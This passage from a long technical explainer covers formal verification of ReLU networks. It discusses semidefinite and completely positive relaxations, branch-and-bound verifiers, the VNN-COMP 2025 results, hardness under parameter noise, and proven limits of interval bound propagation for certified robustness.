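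It is also unclear how much the barrier matters for trained networks. PRIMA's relaxation over groups of three neurons is much weaker than $\mathcal{P}_1$, so using larger groups might settle many of the images PRIMA left undecided. The theorems give no estimate of how far $\mathcal{P}_1$ itself would fall short of exact verification on trained networks.

The poster nevertheless concludes that the result is a reason not to sacrifice efficiency for more precision than current methods have. A few specially built networks don't justify that conclusion, and the gains of OptC2V and PRIMA over the triangle relaxation are evidence against it. In the paper, Mao and colleagues recommend using convex relaxations as a subroutine of a complete method such as branch and bound, and suggest that efficient multi-neuron relaxations could be worthwhile there.

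## Which methods do reach the exact answer, and at what cost?

The theorems of Mao and colleagues rule out exactness for convex relaxations that cover only a fixed fraction of a network's layers at a time. A convex program that relates all the neurons at once can still be exact, and researchers have found one for ReLU networks, although no known algorithm solves it efficiently. The leading complete verifiers instead split a query into cases until a simple relaxation can decide each one.

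### Treating products as variables

Quadratic constraints can describe a ReLU exactly: $r = \mathrm{ReLU}(v)$ if and only if

$$r \ge 0, \qquad r \ge v, \qquad r\,(r - v) = 0.$$

The equation isn't convex. In 2018 Aditi Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang proposed a semidefinite relaxation, which treats each product of two variables as a separate variable. It collects the constant 1, the inputs and the neurons into one vector $s$. The matrix $P = ss^\top$ contains every product, and the quadratic constraints become linear in its entries. For instance, $r^2 = rv$ becomes $P_{rr} = P_{rv}$. The input range $0 \le x \le 1$ becomes $P_{xx} \le P_{1x}$, because $x^2 \le x$ holds exactly on that range.

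A matrix of the form $ss^\top$ has rank one and is positive semidefinite, which means that $a^\top P a \ge 0$ for every vector $a$. The set of positive semidefinite matrices is convex, but requiring rank one makes it nonconvex, so the relaxation drops the rank condition and keeps the other conditions. The resulting program takes polynomial time to solve.

Without the rank condition, a variable can behave like a vector instead of a number, because every positive semidefinite matrix is a table of inner products between vectors. A variable's value is then its inner product with the unit vector $\mathbf{e}$ that stands for the constant 1. On the max network, the following vectors satisfy all the constraints:

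$$\mathbf{e} = (1, 0), \quad \mathbf{x} = (0.854,\, 0.354), \quad \mathbf{y} = (0.854,\, -0.354), \quad \mathbf{r} = (0.354,\, 0.354).$$

For example, $\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{r}$ and $\mathbf{r}\cdot(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{y})$ both equal 0.25. Each vector's first coordinate is the value of its variable, so the output $y + r$ is about 1.207. By the parallelogram law, this is the largest value the relaxation allows, exactly $(1 + \sqrt2)/2$. This bound is much tighter than the triangle's 3/2, but slightly too loose to prove the bound of 1.2. On other networks the semidefinite relaxation can be looser than the triangle, so later versions also include the triangle's inequalities.

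### A convex program with no gap

The vectors above violate a condition that every real run of the network satisfies. Both $r$ and $1 - x$ are non-negative in a real run, so their product is too, but $\mathbf{r}\cdot(\mathbf{e} - \mathbf{x})$ is about −0.07. Brown, Schmerling and colleagues showed in *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (2022) that a strong enough condition of this kind removes the whole error.

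They first rewrite the problem so that every variable is non-negative. Each neuron gets two variables, $r$ and $r^- = r - v$, whose product must be 0, and each inequality gets a slack variable such as $1 - x$. They then require the matrix to be *completely positive*, which means that

$$P = \sum_k s^{(k)} \big(s^{(k)}\big)^\top \quad\text{with no negative entry in any } s^{(k)}.$$

The program also includes each of the network's linear equations in both its original and squared forms. If $q(s) = 0$ is one of these equations, the two constraints together imply $\sum_k q(s^{(k)})^2 = 0$, so the equation holds for each vector $s^{(k)}$. The ReLU constraint requires the products of $r$ and $r^-$ to add up to 0 over all $k$. None of these products is negative, so each must be 0. After rescaling, every $s^{(k)}$ is therefore an actual run of the network, and the output value in $P$ is a weighted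 average of actual outputs. This average can't be below the true minimum or above the true maximum, so the program has no gap.

Verification remains hard, because an algorithm that optimizes over a convex set needs an efficient way to test whether a point belongs to it. *(DNN)²* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) points out that this test is itself NP-hard for completely positive matrices. The completely positive program therefore moves the difficulty from choosing on/off states, where a mixed-integer solver faces it, to testing membership.

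A weaker condition, practical for small networks, is that the matrix be *doubly non-negative*, meaning positive semidefinite with no negative entries. Every completely positive matrix is doubly non-negative, and the reverse holds for matrices up to size 4 × 4 but not in general. On the max network, the maximum under this relaxation is $(10 - \sqrt2)/8$, or about 1.073.

| Convex program | Upper bound for the max network |
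|---|---|
| Triangle | 1.5 |
| Semidefinite | 1.207 |
| Doubly non-negative | 1.073 |
| Completely positive (exact) | 1 |

The sum-of-squares hierarchy is a sequence of growing semidefinite programs that starts from the doubly non-negative relaxation and approaches the completely positive program, but the programs quickly become too large to solve.

### How often are these relaxations exact?

Brown and colleagues tested 100 networks with random weights, two inputs and one hidden layer of ten neurons, and used a mixed-integer solver to find the true minimum. The doubly non-negative relaxation often matched this minimum exactly, but the relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues never did. The earlier semidefinite methods typically had gaps orders of magnitude larger than those of the doubly non-negative relaxation. When Brown and colleagues allowed negative entries in the matrix, the relative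 error rose to between 243 and 51,000, which made the bounds useless.

The matrix has an entry for every pair of variables, and each iteration of a standard solver takes time proportional to the cube of the matrix's side length. In 2026 Zhang and colleagues replaced the matrix with $YY^\top$, where $Y$ has only two columns. This leaves far fewer unknowns, but the problem is no longer convex, and a solution that is only locally optimal gives no valid bound. After solving it, they therefore search for dual variables that prove the solution optimal for the original convex program.

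On 100 random networks of the same shape as before, their method found the exact optimum in 95 per cent of the queries, and the check confirmed that each of these results was exact. They then varied the width and depth, testing 100 random networks of each shape. The doubly non-negative relaxation was exact in all but two instances, and the two-column method found the relaxation's optimum in 84 to 100 per cent of queries, depending on the shape.

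In a separate timing test on toy networks, the standard solver ran out of memory at 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons, while the time for the two-column method grew much more slowly. But the optimality check is still a semidefinite program as large as the original one, so proving a bound does not yet take less computation. Results on random networks with two inputs also provide little evidence about trained image classifiers, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the relaxation stays exact for such classifiers.

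*Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2026) proves that a relaxation is exact for some one-layer networks. The relaxation gives an upper bound $\gamma$ on the output by writing $\gamma$ minus the output as a sum of squared polynomials, some of them multiplied by the constraints. All these terms are non-negative on real runs of the network. "Order 2" means that these terms have degree at most four.

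Their theorem requires each unstable ReLU to share inputs with at most one other. In such a pair, the shared inputs must enter both neurons through the same combination, and each neuron's private inputs must be able to switch it on or off whatever the shared inputs are. The relaxation is then exact if the objective also meets a further condition. The theorem does not cover the pair $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$, because they use different combinations of $a$ and $b$. In a fully connected layer, nearly every neuron shares its inputs with all the others.

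Semidefinite certifiers can run on image classifiers, but they are slow. They usually solve one program for each wrong class. Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026) present a faster method in *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*. Their method solves a single program for all classes, with extra variables that select the class closest to overtaking the correct one. It also removes neurons that are always active by substituting their linear formulas. The table compares this method with two older ones on adversarially trained networks, listing how many correctly classified images each method certified and its average time per image.

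| Network | One program for all classes | Layer-by-layer matrices | The same with added product constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 9×100 | 25 of 96 (5,896 s) | 41 of 96 (559 s) | 41 of 96 (3,699 s) |
| MNIST, 9×200 | 71 of 100 (5,054 s) | 56 of 100 (906 s) | 56 of 100 (12,184 s) |
| CIFAR-100 | 121 of 139 (2,091 s) | 72,136 s for one image | 92,776 s for one image |

On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the single program reduces the time from most of a day to 35 minutes. On MNIST, which has ten, it is slower than the layer-by-layer method, and on the smaller network it also certifies fewer images. Even the fastest run in the table takes more than nine minutes per image, and all three methods are incomplete.

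### Branch and bound

On the max network, a single case split gives the exact answer. The output is $x$ when $x \ge y$ and $y$ otherwise, and both are at most 1 on the unit square.

Branch and bound does this systematically. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, describe the loop as follows:

1. Take a case from the list of open cases and bound the output with a relaxation.
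2. If the bound proves the property, discard the case.
3. Otherwise, find an input at which the relaxed bound violates the property and run the real network on it. If the network violates the property too, stop and report the counterexample.
4. If not, choose an unstable neuron and replace the case with two new ones, in which the neuron's pre-activation is non-negative and negative, respectively.

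With $m$ unstable neurons, at most $m$ successive splits reduce the problem to a linear program. The search therefore ends with the exact answer after at most $2^m$ fully split cases. In practice, the relaxation usually proves most cases long before every neuron has a fixed state.

This argument only works if the relaxation uses the conditions that define each case. Consider again the quantity $w = r - v/2$, the amount by which the maximum exceeds the mean. In the case $v \ge 0$ it equals $v/2$, but backward substitution over the whole square lets $v$ fall to −1 and returns a lower bound of −½. Wang and colleagues' β-CROWN adds a dual variable $\beta \ge 0$ for the condition. Since $\beta v$ is non-negative in this case,

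$$w \;\ge\; \frac{v}{2} - \beta v \;=\; \Big(\frac12 - \beta\Big)v,$$

and $\beta = \tfrac12$ gives the exact bound of 0. The new term only changes the coefficient of $v$ during backward substitution. The verifier can therefore enforce the split without calling a linear programming solver, adjust $\beta$ by gradient steps together with the slopes, and process many cases in parallel on a graphics processor.

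Cutting planes tighten the relaxation further. They are linear inequalities that hold for every real run but exclude some spurious points. The joint inequality that k-ReLU finds for two neurons is an example. GCP-CROWN takes cutting planes from a mixed-integer solver and gives each a dual variable, much as β-CROWN does for splits. BICCOS derives them from the search. If the verifier has proved that no counterexample exists with neuron A on and neuron B off, it can add an inequality that excludes that combination from every other open case.

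The order of the splits also matters. Li and colleagues give an example of two neurons that affect the output equally, one with pre-activation bounds of −2 and 18 and the other with bounds of −4 and 4. A rule based on width would split the first. Suppose the relaxation fails at a point where their pre-activations are 8 and 0. The chord is then 1 above the true ReLU for the wide neuron and 2 above it for the narrow one, so splitting the narrow one removes twice as much error there. Li and colleagues choose neurons by this local error, weighted by its effect on the output, and report smaller searches and shorter times than with established rules.

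### What the verification competition covers

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) compared seven tools on 25 benchmarks. A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for each wrong answer. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines α-CROWN's optimized slopes with β-CROWN's splits and both kinds of cutting planes, and it switches to a mixed-integer solver on smaller networks. NeuralSAT, which came second, adapts a technique that logic solvers use to learn from each failed combination of choices.

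| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 |
| ACAS Xu | advising aircraft to turn | 13,000 | 5 |
| ViT | classifying images with small transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-100 | classifying images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| TinyImageNet | classifying images | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| VGG-16 | classifying images | 138 million | 150,000 |

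Verification is now expected to take much less time than it once did. When the designers of ACAS Xu first verified its 300-neuron networks, a query took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2025 rules allowed 116 seconds per query. They allowed 100 seconds for each CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet query, on networks close in design to those engineers use for image recognition.

Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. Some VGG-16 queries change only a single pixel, which may leave most neurons stable. The vision transformers have about 2,000 times fewer parameters, but their designers removed most of the attention heads and layers to make verification feasible. Neither benchmark entered the main track, which required votes from half the teams. Tools also don't necessarily decide every query in the benchmarks listed in the table. The CIFAR-100 set leaves out images that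 plain CROWN can verify, so it measures progress on harder queries but gives little information about the share of all images that a tool could certify.

*VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) announced the next competition for July 2026, so the 2025 ranking may no longer be current.

### How many pieces does an exact answer need?

A tighter relaxation should need fewer splits. Mao and colleagues cut the input region into convex pieces and ask how many a relaxation needs before its bounds are exact. They prove that $\mathcal{P}_1$, the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation, is exact if the set of possible pre-activations for each piece is a convex polytope at every layer. The convex hulls that $\mathcal{P}_1$ takes then add no spurious values.

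Their two-input network from the previous section, on which $\mathcal{P}_1$ returns a lower bound of 0 instead of 1, needs only three pieces. Cut the input square into the regions where

- $v_2 \le 0$,
- $v_2 \ge 0$ and $v_1 \le 0$,
- both are non-negative.

The first hidden layer maps the first two regions to line segments and the last to a triangle. All three images are convex, and $\mathcal{P}_1$ returns the exact range of 1 to 2.

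IBP can't reach the exact maximum of the max network with any finite number of boxes. One of the boxes must contain a smaller box $[p, 1] \times [q, 1]$ at the corner $(1, 1)$, with $p$ and $q$ below 1. There IBP bounds $y$ by 1 and $x - y$ by $1 - q$, so its upper bound on the output is at least $2 - q$, which exceeds 1. Smaller boxes do reduce the error, and 25 squares of side 0.2 are enough for IBP to prove that the maximum is at most 1.2. Splitting on the neuron instead of the input doesn't help IBP. Even in the case $x \ge y$, it uses only the separate ranges of $y$ and $r$, both $[0, 1]$, so it still returns 2.

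An activation pattern is a list of which neurons are on and which are off. Mao and colleagues also claim that, for every network and every input region, branch and bound needs at least as many pieces as there are activation patterns if it uses a single-neuron relaxation, which treats each neuron separately, and at most that many if it uses a multi-neuron relaxation. They say that DeepPoly needs exactly one piece per pattern.

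A function of one variable is enough to refute this. On the interval from −1 to 1, the network

$$|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

has one pattern for positive $x$ and another for negative $x$. DeepPoly bounds both ReLUs from below by 0, and its two chords add up to $(x+1)/2 + (1-x)/2 = 1$. It returns the exact range of 0 to 1 without any split. A convex function with $k$ kinks, written as a linear function plus a positive multiple of one ReLU per kink, has $k + 1$ patterns on an interval that contains all the kinks, and the triangle relaxation still bounds it exactly in one piece.

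The claim also fails with two inputs. The two-input network above has six activation patterns, ignoring boundaries where a pre-activation is exactly 0, but the triangle relaxation gives exact bounds on the same three pieces that suffice for $\mathcal{P}_1$.

Xu and colleagues show in *SART* that about half of the unstable neurons in the last hidden layer need no binary variable in a mixed-integer solver. When the solver minimizes the output and a neuron's weight is positive, the linear program pushes the neuron's relaxed output $r$ down onto the lower sides of the triangle relaxation, where it equals the true ReLU, so splitting that neuron would gain nothing. Their verifier applies this to each layer in turn while it computes the pre-activation bounds, and it reduced verification time by up to 66.7 per cent compared with β-CROWN.

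Fixing every activation pattern always makes the triangle relaxation exact, and on some networks it is necessary. The max network has two patterns, and the triangle relaxation needs a separate piece for each, while $\mathcal{P}_1$ is exact without a split. Stronger relaxations can therefore reduce the number of pieces on some networks, but not on all. Fewer pieces also don't necessarily mean less total computation, because $\mathcal{P}_1$ takes far more computation than any relaxation in use.

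### Does noise remove the hard cases?

Hardness proofs use networks with carefully chosen weights, so hard networks might be rare, and a small random change to the weights might make them easy. Something similar happens in linear programming, where the simplex method can take exponential time on contrived problems but runs in polynomial time on average after slight random changes to the numbers.

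Soltanalian (2026) proves in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* that small random changes to a network's parameters do not guarantee fast exact verification. The theorem adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $2^{-11}$, about 0.0005, to every weight and bias. Unless randomized algorithms can solve all NP problems in polynomial time with a small chance of error, no sound and complete verifier has a polynomial expected running time for every starting network. This holds even with one hidden layer, at most three inputs per neuron and original weights between −1 and 1. The theorem is about the worst starting network, so it does not imply that trained networks are usually hard to verify.

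The proof turns a logical formula into a network. The formula has $m$ clauses, and each clause holds if at least one of its three conditions holds. Each input represents a variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For each clause, three ReLUs together add ⅓ for every condition that holds, and a fourth subtracts any excess over ⅓. A clause therefore contributes ⅓ if it holds and 0 otherwise. Fractional inputs can't raise the maximum, because rounding each one to 0 or 1 never lowers the output. The network's maximum is therefore one third of the largest number of clauses that can hold at once.

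A proof based on a single unsatisfied clause would fail under the noise, because the clause changes the maximum by only ⅓, while the combined effect of noise on all the weights grows with $m$. Soltanalian instead starts from the stronger theorem that it is NP-hard even to distinguish formulas whose clauses can all hold from formulas in which at least a tenth of the clauses must always fail. Networks built from the first kind have a maximum of $m/3$, and those built from the second have a maximum of at most $3m/10$. A threshold halfway between these values leaves a margin of $m/60$, or about $0.017m$, on either side. The noise is expected to shift the output by at most about $0.009m$, and the probability that it changes the correct answer is at most $e^{-m/8}$. A fast verifier for the noisy networks would therefore also solve the original logical problem.

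## Which classifiers can interval bound propagation never certify?

Branch and bound uses more computation to make up for a loose relaxation. Certified training instead looks for a network on which a fast relaxation, often IBP, is tight. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved that this search can't fully succeed even for some very simple tasks. Their smallest example has three data points on a line.

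### Three points on a line

The inputs −2, 0 and 2 have the labels −, + and −, and a network $f$ classifies each input $x$ by the sign of $f(x)$. At radius 1, the boxes around 0 and 2 both contain the input 1, which cannot have both labels, so a network can be robust around all three points only at radii below 1. Mirman and colleagues call a network completely provably robust if IBP proves the correct sign around every point at every radius below 1.

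The function $x + 1$ would pass if the only points were −2 and 0, because IBP is exact on it. No ReLU network passes with all three points. Suppose, for contradiction, that one did.

1. IBP is sound, so $f$ is positive between −1 and 1 and negative between −3 and −1 and between 1 and 3.
2. ReLU networks are continuous, so $f(-1) = f(1) = 0$.
3. If a network takes the same value at two inputs, then some interval strictly between them has an IBP range that contains this value. (This is a special case of the theorem explained below.) So there are numbers $a$ and $b$ with $-1 < a \le b < 1$ such that IBP's range on $[a, b]$ contains 0.
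4. Let $r$ be the larger of $|a|$ and $|b|$. Then $r$ is below 1 and $[-r, r]$ contains $[a, b]$. IBP's range can't shrink when the box grows, so its range on $[-r, r]$ also contains 0. IBP therefore fails to prove that the output is positive around 0 at radius $r$, which contradicts the assumption.

IBP underestimates the robustness of the network $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which computes $1 - |x|$. On $[-r, r]$, the network's true range is $1 - r$ to 1, so it is robust around 0 at every radius below 1. IBP bounds each ReLU separately, which allows both to equal $r$ at once. The resulting range is $1 - 2r$ to 1, which proves robustness only for radii below ½.

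The radius at which IBP fails depends on the network. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, had already shown that for any continuous function, some network's IBP bounds come arbitrarily close to the function's true range. So for any fixed radius below 1, some network passes at all three points, but no single network does so at every such radius. The proof relies on real numbers, because step 2 needs inputs arbitrarily close to 1. Floating-point arithmetic has a largest number below 1, and Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, proved that exact interval bounds are possible there.

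The result also applies to three images $p - 2v$, $p$ and $p + 2v$, where the largest entry of $v$ is 1 in absolute value and the middle image has a different label from the other two. Putting the affine map $t \mapsto p + tv$ in front of an image classifier gives a network with a single input $t$, and the points −2, 0 and 2 correspond to the three images. IBP maps the interval of radius $r$ around each point to a box within radius $r$ of the corresponding image. An IBP proof for the images at every radius below 1 would therefore also be a proof for the three points, which is impossible.

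This argument works only if one image is exactly the average of two others and the radii approach half the distance between neighbouring images. Both conditions are far from ordinary practice, which weakens Mirman and colleagues' claim that their theorem explains the low accuracy of certified networks.

### The theorem behind step 3

Write $f^\#(B)$ for the range, or box of ranges, that IBP returns on a box $B$, and $\square S$ for the smallest box that contains a set $S$. The general theorem says that if $f$ takes the value $c$ at every point of a closed, bounded, nonempty set $N$, then

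$$c \in f^\#(M) \quad \text{for some box } M \sqsubset \square N.$$

The symbol $\sqsubset$ stands for what Mirman and colleagues call the relative-subset relation. For intervals, $[a, b] \sqsubset [a', b']$ means $a' < a \le b < b'$, or that both intervals are the same single point. For boxes, the relation must hold in every coordinate.

The exception for single points is necessary because of inactive neurons. If a ReLU is off throughout a region, it always outputs 0, so the box around the layer's outputs has zero width in that coordinate. Such a box has no interior, so no $M$ could satisfy a definition that required it to lie in the interior.

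The proof first needs an inversion lemma, which transfers boxes from a network's outputs back to its inputs. Let $X$ be a closed, bounded, nonempty set of inputs and let $Y$ be a box. Then

$$Y \sqsubset \square f(X) \;\Longrightarrow\; Y \subseteq f^\#(X') \;\text{ for some box } X' \sqsubset \square X.$$

For example, let $h(x) = (\mathrm{ReLU}(x), \mathrm{ReLU}(-x))$ and let $X$ contain only −1 and 1. The outputs are $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$, and the smallest box around them is the unit square. This square contains $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, which $h$ never produces because one of its two output coordinates is always 0. By the lemma, IBP must include this point for some interval strictly between −1 and 1. The interval $[-\tfrac12, \tfrac12]$ works because IBP returns the square $[0, \tfrac12]^2$, which contains the point.

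Mirman and colleagues prove the lemma by induction over the operations that make up a network. Every feed-forward ReLU network, including convolutional and residual ones, consists of a few basic operations, and for each one they give a suitable $X'$:

| Operation | Choice of $X'$ |
|---|---|
| Multiply by a nonzero constant | $Y$ divided by the constant |
| Output a constant | the centre of $\square X$ |
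| ReLU, if $X$ contains a positive number | $Y$ itself |
| ReLU, if it does not | the centre of $\square X$ |
| Copy $x$ to $(x, x)$ | the smallest interval that contains both sides of $Y$ |
| Add two numbers | a share of $Y$ for each number, in proportion to its range |

Addition takes the most work. Let the two numbers range over intervals with centres $a$ and $b$ and half-widths $r_a$ and $r_b$, at least one of them positive. Let $Y$ have centre $y$ and half-width $r_y$. The lemma's condition puts $Y$ strictly inside the range of possible sums, which has centre $a + b$ and half-width $r_a + r_b$. The interval for the first number then gets

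$$\text{centre } a + r_a\,\frac{y - a - b}{r_a + r_b}, \qquad \text{half-width } \frac{r_a\, r_y}{r_a + r_b},$$

and the second number gets the same with $a$ and $b$ exchanged. The centres add up to $y$ and the half-widths to $r_y$, so the sums cover exactly $Y$. If the numbers range from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 3, for instance, and $Y$ is $[1, 3]$, then $Y$ is the middle half of the possible sums. The formula picks the middle half of each range, from ¼ to ¾ and from ¾ to 2¼. If all points in $X$ have the same sum, $Y$ is a single number and the centre of $\square X$ is enough.

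Networks compose these operations, so the lemma must also hold for a composition $g(h(x))$. Applying it to $g$ gives a box strictly inside the box around $h$'s outputs, and applying it to $h$ then turns that box into one strictly inside $\square X$.

The theorem itself follows by a similar induction. For addition, every point of $N$ has the form $(t, c - t)$. If $t$ ranges from $t_1$ to $t_2$ over $N$, the centre of $\square N$ is

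$$\left(\frac{t_1 + t_2}{2},\; c - \frac{t_1 + t_2}{2}\right).$$

These two coordinates also add up to $c$, so $M$ can be the centre alone. IBP's result is correct here, because the true sum at the centre is $c$.

The mistake appears when other operations come before the addition. Suppose $f(x) = g(h(x))$ equals $c$ on all of $N$. Then $g$ equals $c$ on all of $h(N)$, so by induction there is a box $M' \sqsubset \square h(N)$ on which the IBP range of $g$ contains $c$. The inversion lemma gives a box $M \sqsubset \square N$ whose IBP output under $h$ contains $M'$. The IBP range of $f$ on $M$ therefore contains $c$, even if $h$ maps no input in $M$ to a point of $M'$.

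For $1 - |x|$, $h$ is the pair of ReLUs from the example and $g$ subtracts their sum from 1. The inputs −1 and 1 give $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$, and $g$ is 0 at both points and at the centre $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. IBP first includes the centre at radius ½, where the certificate for this network fails.

### When a function leaves a value and returns to it

The theorem holds for every ReLU network, including those on which IBP is exact, so it doesn't always mean that IBP has made an error. IBP's range on $M$ contains $c$, which is an error only if $f$ never takes the value $c$ on $M$.

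A flat stretch therefore doesn't force IBP to be inexact. ReLU is 0 at both −2 and −1, and IBP's bounds on an interval between them include 0, which is correct because ReLU is 0 there. The function $1 - |x|$ is also 0 at two inputs, −1 and 1, but it is positive between them, so any network that computes it must have inexact IBP bounds on some interval between −1 and 1, however many neurons or layers it has.

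A continuous function of one variable that both rises and falls must leave some value and later return to it, so no ReLU network can compute such a function with exact IBP bounds on every interval. Baader and colleagues later proved that every monotone continuous piecewise linear function on an interval does have such a network.

The theorem supports a statement about functions that leave a value and return to it. In the abstract of the journal version, *The Fundamental Limits of Neural Networks for Interval Certified Robustness* (2022), Mirman and colleagues make the broader claim that no one can build non-invertible functions so that interval analysis is precise everywhere. Read literally, this would include ReLU, which is not invertible because it sends every negative number to 0.

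With two inputs, even some monotone functions, such as the maximum of $x$ and $y$, have no network whose IBP bounds are exact on every box. The maximum is 1 at both $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and the smallest box around these points is the unit square. For any network that computes the maximum, the theorem gives a box strictly inside the square whose IBP range includes 1. But $x$ and $y$ are both below 1 on that box, so their maximum is too, and the IBP bound is inexact.

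The sum $x + y$ is also 1 at both corners, and IBP is exact on it. The difference is that the sum is 1 along the whole line between them, including the centre of the square.

### Many points and one hidden layer

The three-point result needs radii arbitrarily close to 1. For networks with one hidden layer, Mirman and colleagues prove a limit that also applies at a fixed smaller radius. They place $k$ points at $2, 4, 6, \dots, 2k$ with alternating labels, and require the network to output exactly −1 or 1 at each point, according to its label. Then for any $\alpha$ above 0 and at most 1, IBP can't prove any one-hidden-layer ReLU network robust at radius $\alpha$ on

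$$\left\lceil \frac{2}{\alpha} \right\rceil + 5$$

or more of these points. That is 9 points for $\alpha = 0.5$ and 25 points for $\alpha = 0.1$.

The reason is that in a network with a single hidden layer, neurons that are needed in one place add to IBP's error in others. Such a network has the form

$$f(x) = d + \sum_i m_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(n_i x + b_i).$$

Each term is 0 on one side of its kink and has slope $m_i n_i$ on the other. Consider a point $p$ with output 1 and a neuron that is active on the whole interval from $p - \alpha$ to $p + \alpha$. At one end of the interval, its term is $\alpha\,|m_i n_i|$ lower than at $p$. IBP uses this worst value for every neuron, even if some terms are lowest at the left end and others at the right. So

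$$\text{IBP's lower bound} \;\le\; 1 - \alpha \sum_{\text{active}} |m_i n_i|,$$

where the sum covers the neurons that are active on the whole interval. In the network's true output, rising and falling terms partly cancel, but in this sum they never do.

From one point to the next, the output changes by 2 over a distance of 2, so its average slope alternates between 1 and −1. Each reversal requires a total slope change of at least 2. The slope can change only at kinks, and each kink changes it by $|m_i n_i|$. A neuron with a kink is active at every point on one side of it, either the left or the right.

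Between the second point and the second-last there are $k - 4$ reversals, so the sizes of the kinks there add up to at least $2(k-4)$. Each neuron that produces one of these kinks is active around either the first point or the last, so the sum in the bound is at least $k - 4$ at one of those two points. With 9 points and $\alpha = 0.5$, the sum is at least 5, and IBP's lower bound there is at most $1 - 2.5 = -1.5$. (If the label there is −, the upper bound is at least 1.5.) With 25 points and $\alpha = 0.1$, the lower bound is at most −1.1.

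Mirman and colleagues use a longer induction that adds two points at a time and tracks the neurons by direction. The direct count above gives a slightly stronger result because it already rules out 6 points at radius 0.5 and 14 at radius 0.1.

The requirement that the outputs be exactly −1 or 1 is easy to overlook, and the abstract of the 2021 paper leaves it out. If all the outputs had the same size, rescaling the last layer would make them −1 and 1, so the requirement would exclude nothing. But outputs of different sizes can avoid the limit. Consider

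$$f(x) = -9 + 6\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) - 24\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-4) + 72\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-6) - \dots$$

where each new term has a kink at the next point and −3 times the previous weight. The outputs at 2, 4, 6 and so on are −3, 9, −27 and so on. At radius ¼, IBP's bound clears 0 by 1.5 at every point, no matter how many there are. The error still accumulates from left to right, but the outputs grow along with it. This becomes impractical quickly. The theorem's limit at radius ¼ is 13 points, and by then the output is about 1.6 million in absolute value.

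A network that has to approximate a particular function can't choose larger outputs. No one-hidden-layer network with nearly exact IBP bounds can approximate a zigzag that alternates between −1 and 1 at enough points. *Expressivity of Certified Neural Networks* (2024), a doctoral thesis from ETH Zurich, states more generally that ReLU networks with one hidden layer are not universal approximators under IBP analysis. Without the certification requirement, one hidden layer is enough to approximate any continuous function.

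### A robust network that IBP can't prove robust

The limits come from IBP, because robust networks for these tasks do exist. For any finite set of points on a line with labels −1 and 1, Mirman and colleagues construct a one-hidden-layer ReLU network that is robust at every radius below half the smallest distance $\delta$ between two points. For each point $x_i$ with label $l_i$, they add a tent-shaped function, multiplied by $l_i$:

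$$\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{x - x_i + \delta}{\delta}\right) - \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{2(x - x_i)}{\delta}\right) + \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{x - x_i - \delta}{\delta}\right).$$

The tent is 1 at $x_i$ and falls to 0 at distance $\delta$ on either side. It is above ½ at any input closer than $\delta/2$ to $x_i$. At most one other tent is nonzero at such an input, and it is below ½ there, so the sum has the correct sign.

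For the three points −2, 0 and 2, this network's true range within radius $r$ of 0 is again $1 - r$ to 1, for any $r$ below 1. IBP returns $1 - 4r$ to $1 + 2r$, which proves robustness only for radii below ¼. Near 0, this network computes the same function as $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which IBP can prove robust up to radius ½, but this network uses more neurons whose slopes cancel.

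### Other activation functions

Mirman and colleagues state that their theorems extend to any monotone, bounded activation, but for the three-point result the activation should also be continuous. A hard step from 0 to 1 is monotone and bounded, and two such steps, at −1 and 1, can classify the three points with exact IBP bounds at every radius below 1. The proof works almost unchanged for a continuous monotone activation, such as sigmoid or tanh, because the activation still maps the ends of an interval to the ends of the output interval and takes every value in between.

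The one-hidden-layer result does not extend in this way. The activation that clips its input to the range from 0 to 1 is a counterexample, although it is continuous, monotone and bounded. For any $\alpha$ below 1, there is a gap of width $2(1 - \alpha)$ between the boxes around neighbouring points. A network can have one clipped neuron for each gap, which rises from 0 to 1 there and is constant on every box. If the output weights alternate between 2 and −2, the network can output exactly −1 or 1 on each box, and IBP's lower and upper bounds both equal that output, for any number of points. The ReLU proof fails here because a clipped neuron is constant after its step, so it adds no error on later boxes. Two layers of ReLUs can compute the same clipping, so the limit on alternating points does not apply to deeper ReLU networks.

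The absolute value is not monotone, and neither theorem covers it. A network with $|x|$ as an activation can compute $1 - |x|$ with a single neuron. IBP takes the exact range of each activation on an interval, so it returns $[1 - r, 1]$ on $[-r, r]$ and proves all three points robust at every radius below 1. The induction fails at the activation step because the absolute value is 1 at −1 and at 1, but no interval strictly between them has an IBP range that contains 1. Mirman and colleagues tried such activations in preliminary experiments and found the networks no easier to train or certify.

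## How can certifiable networks still approximate every continuous function?

No ReLU network can compute $1 - |x|$ with exact IBP bounds on every interval. But a network can approximate the function as closely as we like, with IBP bounds that are as close as we like to the function's true range on every interval. In *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, Baader and colleagues proved this for every continuous function.

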